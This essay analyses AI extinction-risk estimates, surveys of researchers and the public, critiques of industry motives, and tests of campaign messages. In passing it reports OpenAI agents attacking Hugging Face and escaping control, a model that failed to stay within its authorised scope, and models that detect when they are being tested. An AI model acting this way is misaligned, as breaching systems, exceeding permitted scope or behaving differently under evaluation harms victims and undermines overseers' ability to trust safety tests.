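A p(doom) is a degree of belief that reflects how someone weighs arguments and experience. It is not based on an observed frequency, because there are no known cases of a civilisation building superintelligence. The number also depends heavily on which outcomes count as doom in the question.

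The much-quoted median of 5 per cent comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Respondents estimated how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), sets no deadline and does not mention superintelligence, unlike New Humanist's summary of the result. A researcher who expects people to hand all important decisions to machines for good, without anyone dying, could reasonably give a high answer, so it is wrong to report that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

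The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a mean of 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median. This happens when a minority give very high answers. If five people answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65 per cent, for example, the median is 5 and the mean is 16.2. A speaker can therefore accurately quote the mean to alarm an audience or the median to calm it.

AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, published a newer round in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the median had doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent without a great change in overall opinion. Respondents answered in December 2024, long before the Hugging Face attack, so events in 2026 can't explain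 the rise.

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent responded. After removing people they had invited by mistake, the organisers analysed answers from 1,580. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the figures are too high. On the other hand, the organisers think staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the six venues.

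Another result from the same survey shows how much wording matters. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave a date 56 years later, 2098, though the two questions sound nearly the same.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much. Audience members surveyed before a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a version of the 2023 question. The organisers partly attribute the difference from the 2023 result to who chooses to attend such an event. They also note that they added the word "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and asked more than two years later.

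Estimates from well-known individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, over 95 for Yudkowsky, 20 for Yoshua Bengio, 10 to 25 for Amodei and less than 0.01 for Yann LeCun. It attributes the spread partly to different definitions of doom and partly to different assumptions about how AI will develop, how hard alignment is and how institutions will respond. Some of these people may also be answering different questions, with one estimating the risk if the world carries on as it is and another the risk after allowing for people's efforts to avoid it.

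Even a single person's figures can be hard to compare. According to Root.cz's *Geoffrey Hinton říká, že s pravděpodobností 10-20 % lidstvo vymře*, Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. On Newsnight he accepted a figure of 10 per cent within ten years. If that risk held in each decade, it would add up to about 27 per cent over 30 years, which is above the range he gave in 2024. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that he also told Newsnight his time horizon had shrunk from 30–50 years to perhaps ten or less, which fits the higher estimate.

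| Who | Figure | Outcome | Within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | 10% | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |

Hubinger's claim is much stronger than the researchers' median because it covers a worse outcome in a shorter time, though a journalist could describe most of these estimates as "a 10 per cent chance of doom".

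### Who counts as an expert

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that Coxon and Hubinger both seem sincere, and instead faults the journalists who interviewed them. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether he had anything more, since anyone who read the news could have told the same story. Nobody seemed curious either about how Hubinger had reached his figure, which to Ball looks "plucked out of thin air".

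Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to how the coverage decided who was an expert. Ball quotes her in Prospect as saying that journalists readily believe people from the industry, whether excited or terrified, but ignore critics or confine them to the "sceptics box". She wants many other kinds of expertise in the discussion. She has a point, because any way AI could cause extinction would involve computer security, biology, politics and perhaps war, and someone who trains language models has special knowledge of only part of that. Ball makes the same complaint about optimistic forecasts, noting that people who develop drugs are incredulous when Hassabis predicts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

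But industry experience is valuable for some questions. Coxon told Axios that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, and that he and his colleagues saw this every day. Employees notice this sort of thing before anyone else, and it affects how far we can trust safety tests. Ball's criticism of Hubinger's number is fair, since Hubinger did not show how he reached it, but it applies equally to very low numbers such as LeCun's 0.01 per cent, which is also not based on an observed frequency.

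The 10 per cent estimate can't be confined to people inside the leading companies, since the 2024 survey found the same median in a sample that probably underrepresented them. But everyone in that sample worked in AI, so the survey can't satisfy Bender. Ball's examples show that some interviewers were credulous, but not how common this was. To find out, someone would have to sample articles and count whom they quote.

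Palisade Research, a non-profit, has filmed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to show that Coxon was not alone. It had released 12 of its 22 interviews when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts it at 10 per cent or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented, so the series shows that such fears exist inside the companies but not how widespread they are. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of DeepMind, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

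### Fear as advertising

Critics have suggested several ways the warnings might make money, the crudest being that they advertise the product. Shortly before Amodei's essay came out, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said the AI companies were emphasising security because they planned to sell security products. He asked, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him alongside the chief executives' replies. The investor Michael Burry said that talk of dangerous AI could provide useful "hype & puffery" before the companies sold shares to the public, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus.

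A company can appeal to both customers and investors by saying that its current models are safe enough to sell and its future ones powerful enough to end civilisation. Hubinger's reply fits this description fairly well. But Hubinger also admitted that the company has no plan for controlling the AI it is trying to build, which a marketing department would not want said.

Coxon is a poor fit for the theory. His Anthropic shares had not vested, so he gained nothing from a higher valuation of the company. He kept his OpenAI shares, however. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when the Stanford professor Robert Reich pressed him on this in November, he answered "I like money, bro" and agreed that it was "blood money". This makes him look worse as a moral example but does less damage to his testimony, because those shares would probably lose value if governments adopted the temporary ban on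 improving models that he has suggested.

The companies have also accepted some setbacks. OpenAI paused training of its latest models for about two weeks in August. On 12 September Altman said that going public that year would be "ill-advised" given the safety concerns. Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

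Some of these sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than others. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that OpenAI's finance chief had already told staff that a listing could come as early as 2027, so Altman may have given up little. Shelving a finished model is better evidence, since a company that only wanted to look powerful could have released it with a frightening press notice. But OpenAI had reason to hold back a model that went outside its limits even if no one there believed AI could cause extinction, because another break-in after the Hugging Face incident could have been ruinous.

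### Fear as a route to friendly rules

Regulatory capture is a more serious charge because it doesn't depend on the warnings impressing customers. Suppose a new safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would barely notice, while a start-up with $10 million would close. The large company might therefore welcome the rule, and fear of superintelligence could help it pass.

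David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known version of this accusation on X on 14 October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He was answering an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

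Sacks, who had left the White House by the time of Amodei's essay, made the charge more pointed. He wrote that the companies were the ones at the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. He added that demanding their preferred rules first would look like "blackmail". Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name".

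Amodei's own text gives them some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Evaluators alone would do little to protect the leading companies, but a limit on the rate of progress might, because the company in front would keep its lead if every company slowed down together.

Yet a company that truly feared the race, and expected rivals to overtake it if it stopped alone, would also ask for a rule that stopped everyone. Fishing crews who want to save a fish stock ask for quotas for the same reason. Competitors that agree among themselves to build less, as Sacks recommends, may violate competition law, which is why Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination need government support. Altman thinks companies can start coordinating without waiting for that support.

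Irving agrees with Sacks that the companies could stop on their own, and says they exaggerate how much the race is a coordination problem. His criticism is harder for them to answer than Sacks's because he gives humanity even odds of survival, so nobody could accuse him of playing down the danger.

What a company asks legislators for is better evidence of its motives than what it says about its fears. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. All of these would burden Anthropic as well as its rivals, but a speed limit could still protect Anthropic's position, and an audit requirement that applied to everyone could hurt smaller companies more. Whether the laws would favor Anthropic depends on who has to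 comply and who sits on the body that writes the standards. American lobbying disclosures list how much a company spent and which subjects it lobbied on, but not whether it wanted a stricter or weaker bill.

### Fear as reputation

A company may also issue warnings to improve its reputation. Quartz read an earlier essay by Amodei, from January 2026, partly as "a positioning statement". Besides attracting customers, a good reputation can help a company recruit. Researchers with rare skills can choose where to work, and many would prefer an employer that takes the dangers seriously.

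Amodei says openly that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic and also improves its competitors' behaviour. In his November essay he writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to mention the practice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it, which he calls a race to the top.

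The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but doubts that it works so neatly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he suggests that candidates may name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts people. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead this race to the top, and that this encourages others to race towards it too.

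The charge that Anthropic benefits from a reputation for safety is probably true, but it is the least damaging. Hospitals benefit from a reputation for clean operating theatres, and patients still want the theatres clean. The more important question is whether Anthropic's practice matches its reputation, and Coxon's evidence on this is mixed. He accused the company of gambling with people's lives, but he also told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared it would.

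### How much a motive matters

A motive changes how much people learn from hearing a warning, but it can't make the warning false. A building may be on fire even if the warning comes from a company that sells smoke alarms.

Suppose someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI poses a grave danger. Suppose also that insiders would raise the alarm nine times in ten if it did and three times in ten if it didn't. On hearing the alarm, that person should raise their estimate to 25 per cent. But if raising the alarm is so profitable that insiders would do it nine times in ten either way, the warning provides no evidence, and the estimate should stay at one in ten. It should not drop to zero, as it sometimes does when people decide that a warning is marketing.

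By the same reasoning, warnings from people with less to gain deserve more weight. Samuel Butler, Alan Turing and I. J. Good had no AI product to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers. In 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026), a Hungarian report on his interview with the Guardian, he says that Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks, don't care and want the money. He also says he is not a doomer, meaning that he does not necessarily expect AI to wipe out humanity. Nearly everyone has some stake, and a person famous for a prediction can become attached to it, but profit doesn't explain Hinton's warnings very well.

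The critics have interests too. Huang sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down, Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Gomez runs a rival that the leaders' rules could shut out. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss Amodei, it would be enough to dismiss them too, leaving only academics to listen to. A more sensible approach is to discount all of them somewhat and look at their arguments. The newsletter writer Alberto does this in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He takes Amodei's worries at face value, on the grounds that people can find flaws in the message without rejecting it.

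Some evidence hardly depends on trusting anyone's character. The METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, drew on what the agents wrote and did. OpenAI invited the investigators, so it is reasonable to ask what they were able to see. But their findings, unlike Hubinger's 10 per cent figure, can be checked against records.

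## What the public believes, and which messages move people to act

About half of Americans think AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, while 26 per cent see the warnings as marketing, according to a poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico in the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But people can believe a warning is sincere without trusting the person who gives it. Later that month, 74 per cent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

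### The polls of autumn 2026

Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen per cent called this almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks the answers down by vote in the 2024 presidential election. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17 per cent chose "almost certain", but 26 per cent of Harris voters chose "significant", compared with 17 per cent of Trump voters.

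Reuters and Ipsos finished a four-day online poll of 1,277 adults on 20 September. As The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports, 73 per cent said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Fifty-five per cent thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent. That rise could be chance, because each poll has a margin of error of about three points, which makes the margin on the difference between them about four.

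Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 35 per cent were somewhat concerned, which together make up the 73 per cent reported in headlines. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

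Someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to design a virus would also choose the humans, so that 52 per cent does not show that the public puts present-day harms above existential risk. It does suggest that most people fear something else more than the scenario most safety researchers describe, in which a machine pursues its own goal against its makers' wishes.

On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow development but not stop it. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC then surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. Their report, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and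 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

A poll for ABC News and the Washington Post followed in late October. Ipsos gave respondents a list of possible consequences of AI and asked how great the risk of each was. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the shares who saw a high risk:

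- AI hacking into secure computer systems, 73 per cent;
- the loss of many jobs, 65 per cent;
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 62 per cent;
- greater economic inequality, 54 per cent;
- human extinction, 33 per cent.

The 33 per cent is far lower than Quinnipiac's 73 mostly because the two pollsters counted different levels of concern. Only 38 per cent told Quinnipiac they were very concerned, and 37 per cent told Public First that the risk was significant or almost certain. The three pollsters asked different questions, but each found that a third or slightly more of Americans take the danger very seriously. The larger majorities include many people whose concern is mild.

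### How the wording changes the answer

Support for halting AI development ranges from under a third to over two-thirds, depending on how the pollster asks. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report on the poll, 30 per cent wanted to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, 47 per cent wanted to slow down, 14 per cent to keep the present pace and 5 per cent to speed up.

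Public First asked people to choose between pausing AI development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it because of the benefits. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, asked in its survey about halting development until companies prove that AI is safe. Common Dreams reports on a fourth poll, in which Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal.

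| Poll | What people considered | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stopping, as one of four options on pace | 30% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pausing or continuing | 48% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A pause until guardrails exist, plus a ban on superintelligence | Over two-thirds |

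The middle option probably explains much of the gap between the Quinnipiac and Politico polls. Quinnipiac let people say they wanted to slow AI down, while the Politico poll offered only a pause, continuing, or "don't know", which 22 per cent chose. Citing the same Quinnipiac question, a campaigner can truthfully say that 77 per cent of Americans want to stop or slow AI, and an opponent that only 30 per cent want to stop it.

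Poll results are more informative when the question mentions a drawback. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch sounds as if it has no drawback, so it is not surprising that few people would turn one down. Quinnipiac also found 86 per cent support for requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". Because Quinnipiac's respondents accepted slower development, their answer is better evidence of what they would support in practice. The 91 per cent who told Quinnipiac that guardrails are important did not have to accept a drawback or any particular guardrail. Similarly, Gallup found that 97 per cent agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, but only 54 per cent thought the government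 should write them.

Politicians mention competition with China more than any other drawback of guardrails. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development of AI and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent chose safe and responsible development and 23 per cent chose staying ahead of the world. But 69 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents also said that competing with China in AI was important, as El Balad notes. Most people want both safety and the lead, so polls can show which they would give up only by making them choose.

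Some poll questions are so broad that a "yes" tells us little. A September 2025 poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years. Its examples were developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons, and blackmailing users. Sixty-three per cent said yes. Anyone who thinks a criminal could use a chatbot to write a blackmail letter should say yes, whatever they believe about weapons.

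Different groups can also respond very differently to the same wording. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the sentence from the Statement on AI Risk, and 70 per cent agreed with it. The Harvard Undergraduate Association asked 273 students about the same sentence the following year, and about 40 per cent agreed.

### Why worried people may do nothing

Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about. Suppose 73 of 100 voters say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but all 100 care more about prices, health care and crime. A pollster who asks about AI will report 73 per cent concern, but a candidate could ignore AI without losing votes.

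The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public engagement with AI risk, found a gap of this kind in June 2025. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on the results and reports that around 60 per cent of people in various polls, including Seismic's, were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet the public ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

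One reason is that a question about AI prompts people to think about it, and they can say they are concerned without having to do anything. Another is that few people expect AI to change their own lives much. In a poll for the Economist at the turn of June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that only 19 per cent of Americans expected a great deal of impact, while 38 per cent expected a little or none.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that many people do not see AI as a separate problem. In the Seismic survey, women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI than others. They argue that people with less money already feel the system is not working for them and see AI as one more part of it. Such a person might tell a pollster that their biggest problem is insecure work, without mentioning that AI adds to that concern.

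People may also see nothing useful to do. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota. He worries mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also brought up *The Terminator*, but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Voting gives him no obvious solution either, since 39 per cent of people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans.

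How highly voters rank AI matters for guardrails because, as Trippenbach and colleagues point out from research on policymaking, officials and organised interests mostly settle the issues that voters rank low. A majority can therefore favour safety standards for years without any being adopted, so the paper examines what would make people act, which is a harder question than what worries them.

### Testing eighteen messages

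Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages about AI, all similar in length, with three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They tested the messages on 20 and 21 October 2025 on 1,063 Americans, recruited online through five panel providers. They weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

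The method was maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which people see a few messages at a time and pick the most and the least compelling. Each respondent did this 15 times, with four randomly chosen messages each time, and so saw each message a little over three times on average. This avoids the problems with rating each message from one to ten, where many people give high marks to nearly everything and some are harsher than others.

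Picking the most and least compelling of four messages settles five of the six possible pairs. The most compelling message beats the other three, and the two in the middle both beat the least compelling. Only the order of the middle two remains unknown.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times they saw it. If people saw a message 1,000 times and picked it as most compelling 350 times and least compelling 150 times, it would score 0.20. A message that people picked equally often as most and least compelling would score zero.

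Messages about jobs performed best overall, and those about existential risk performed worst. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied the least, so it made little difference which of the three messages people saw. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores, raised by Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, although people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups. Its best result was fourth of six, among those aged 18 to 24, which appears to contradict the paper's abstract, where it is called the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

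Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the low score. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself sounds unrealistic. They also engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, such as a job or a child, and an AI takeover is hard to relate to.

The test did not check any of these explanations, and the first fits the results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, as do messages about children if people connect them with suicide, yet both outperformed messages about existential risk. The third explanation fits better, since most people have a job or know a child.

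### What last place means

MaxDiff can show that people find one message more compelling than another, but not whether they find either compelling. If everyone rated the jobs messages nine out of ten for making them want to act, and the extinction messages eight, they would choose the jobs messages over the extinction messages every time. They would do the same if the ratings were two and one, so the scores would be identical. One of the six themes had to come last, even if all six would have moved people to protest.

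Averages can also hide a committed minority. Suppose one person in ten always picks the extinction message as the most compelling and the other nine always pick it as the least. The message would get a very low score of minus 0.8, yet campaigns often depend on people like that one in ten. Quinnipiac's 38 per cent who are very concerned about human survival represent roughly 100 million American adults. If one in a hundred of them wrote to Congress, Congress would receive a million letters.

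The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative, but they asked people to pick messages in an online survey and did not count signatures or calls. Jobs was the winning theme. Participants in the researchers' focus groups also cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to politics because they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs could therefore win the survey but lead people to retrain instead of taking political action.

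Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. The mental health average fell sharply because of one odd line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero. Three different messages about existential risk might also have changed that theme's average, though probably not enough to move it from last place to first.

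The paper's authors have a stake in the subject. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the summary on the think tank's website, says that mobilising people around everyday concerns can create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks. The paper therefore recommends the sort of campaign that its authors' organisations might run, which is a good reason to repeat its test. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the test, because the authors also take existential risk seriously and write as members of the AI safety community, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to do badly.

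A bigger problem is that the test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and almost a year before Coxon's resignation. The paper argues that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. It also explains that the 1983 television film *The Day After* could move audiences with a nuclear war that had not happened because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of other cities. By that reasoning, warnings about AI escaping control should work better now that there has been a real escape. The high rating for hacking in the October 2026 ABC poll fits this, although no earlier poll used the same question to show how much the rating rose. The incident may have raised fear of hacking more than fear of death, because the victim was a company and there is no such example for extinction.

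### An hour with the argument

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* studies an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 that gave people about an hour to consider extinction, rather than the few seconds a slogan gives them. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and then took audience questions. About 180 people attended, and the paper compares the answers of the 89 who completed a survey both before and after.

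Respondents were asked an adapted version of the AI researchers' question about extinction or permanent disempowerment and told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to 60–80 per cent, and the mean rose by about six points to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change theirs. Agreement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

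People who knew less beforehand moved more:

| Previous familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern is interesting, but the groups are very small. The 60 per cent in the first row is nine people, and the 20 per cent in the last is two. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. That doesn't necessarily mean they had understood the subject, because an hour spent on a subject can make people overconfident.

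The results are only weak evidence against the idea that talk of human extinction makes people stop listening, because anyone who avoids thinking about death could have stayed at home. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard an hour of argument and thought the organisers wanted them to. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, which does not invalidate the numbers but is a good reason for someone else to repeat it. Nobody checked whether the change lasted or led anyone to act.

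Studies that randomly assign people to messages can rule out some of these problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have run such experiments on existential warnings, but they were testing whether the warnings distract people from present-day harms. The Harvard survey provides some evidence about persuasion and the message test provides some about preference, but neither measured whether people acted.

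### Whether extinction talk moves people

After the events of 2026, extinction warnings still seem less effective than warnings about jobs. In the ABC poll, Americans were about twice as likely to see a high risk of mass job losses as of extinction, even after weeks of headlines about extinction. But in the AP-NORC poll, keeping AI under human control was as popular a priority as protecting workers, and losing control is the central fear in the argument about superintelligence. People may respond poorly to "everyone could die" but well to "someone must be able to switch it off", although a campaigner could use either to argue for the same law.

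Trippenbach and colleagues also make the stronger claim that years of prominent extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public. They point out that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement and open letter. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Searches are a rough measure, since people can worry about a subject without looking up those exact words. Still, the contrast suggests that one family's story drew more public interest in regulation than several statements by eminent scientists.

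September 2026 was a larger test, and general opinion of AI hardly moved. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September the figure was 53 per cent. The share who think AI is moving too fast also looks steady, at 63 per cent in February in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and 64 per cent in the AP-NORC poll. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were not sure, and 75 per cent of those who gave an opinion said "too quickly". Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that YouGov found 71 per cent in May, between the two polls. Differences between pollsters are large enough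 to hide a modest change in either direction.

The warnings got attention. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of people said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. AI also became an election issue that autumn. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report from iDNES.cz that draws on the Washington Post, describes AI and data centres as important topics in the races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the administration's policy, particularly its support for data centres. People can see a data centre from the road and object to it at a planning meeting, so Trippenbach and colleagues would have predicted its prominence as an issue. That prominence suggests that AI has gained salience since 2025, though mostly for reasons other than extinction.

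The evidence suggests that messages about jobs and children reach the most people, but it does not show that extinction warnings fail to move anyone. A direct test would send different messages to randomly chosen people, count how many signed a petition or called their representative, and record what they asked for. Someone who fears for a job may demand retraining or a tax on automation, and a parent may demand age limits for chatbots. Neither demand would restrain a company building a superintelligence, though Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public attention to AI's everyday harms will also build support for measures against the larger danger.

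## The argument from superintelligence to guardrails

People who fear superintelligence want limits on the companies that might build it, and their argument has more steps than they usually spell out:

1. Companies may build a superintelligence soon.
2. It may escape human control.
3. The loss would then be vast and irreversible.
4. Rules made after that would come too late.
5. Rules made now would lower the risk at an acceptable cost.
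6. People should therefore demand such rules now.

The word "may" makes the first two steps easy to accept, but it covers a chance of one in a million as well as one in two. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how large the chance is and on the benefits and drawbacks of the rules.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Audits are little use to someone who believes that. New Humanist reports that Yudkowsky has suggested the United States consider airstrikes on rogue data centres if international regulation fails. In the same article, Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10 per cent within 30 years if governments do not regulate AI strongly, which assumes that rules would help. Yoshua Bengio told the magazine that the world had decades to respond to climate change and may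 not get as long with AI. In *Science* in 2024, Hinton, Bengio and colleagues called for "governance mechanisms matched to the magnitude of the risks", including the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems and expert agencies that could act quickly.

### Multiplying the loss by its probability

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5 per cent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 400 million lives. The figure is a way to compare risks and decide how much to spend on reducing them. It is not a prediction of 400 million deaths, since in this scenario either everyone dies or no one does.

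A rule that cuts the risk by one hundredth, from 5 to 4.95 per cent, would save 4 million lives in expectation. If the risk is only 0.01 per cent, the expected loss is 800,000 lives, and the same proportional cut would save 8,000. The table adds two rules of different strength and uses an assumed cost of $40 billion for each rule.

| Risk without the rule | Share of the risk it removes | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
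|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | One hundredth | 4 million | $10,000 |
| 5% | One hundred-thousandth | 4,000 | $10 million |
| 0.01% | One half | 400,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.01% | One hundredth | 8,000 | $5 million |

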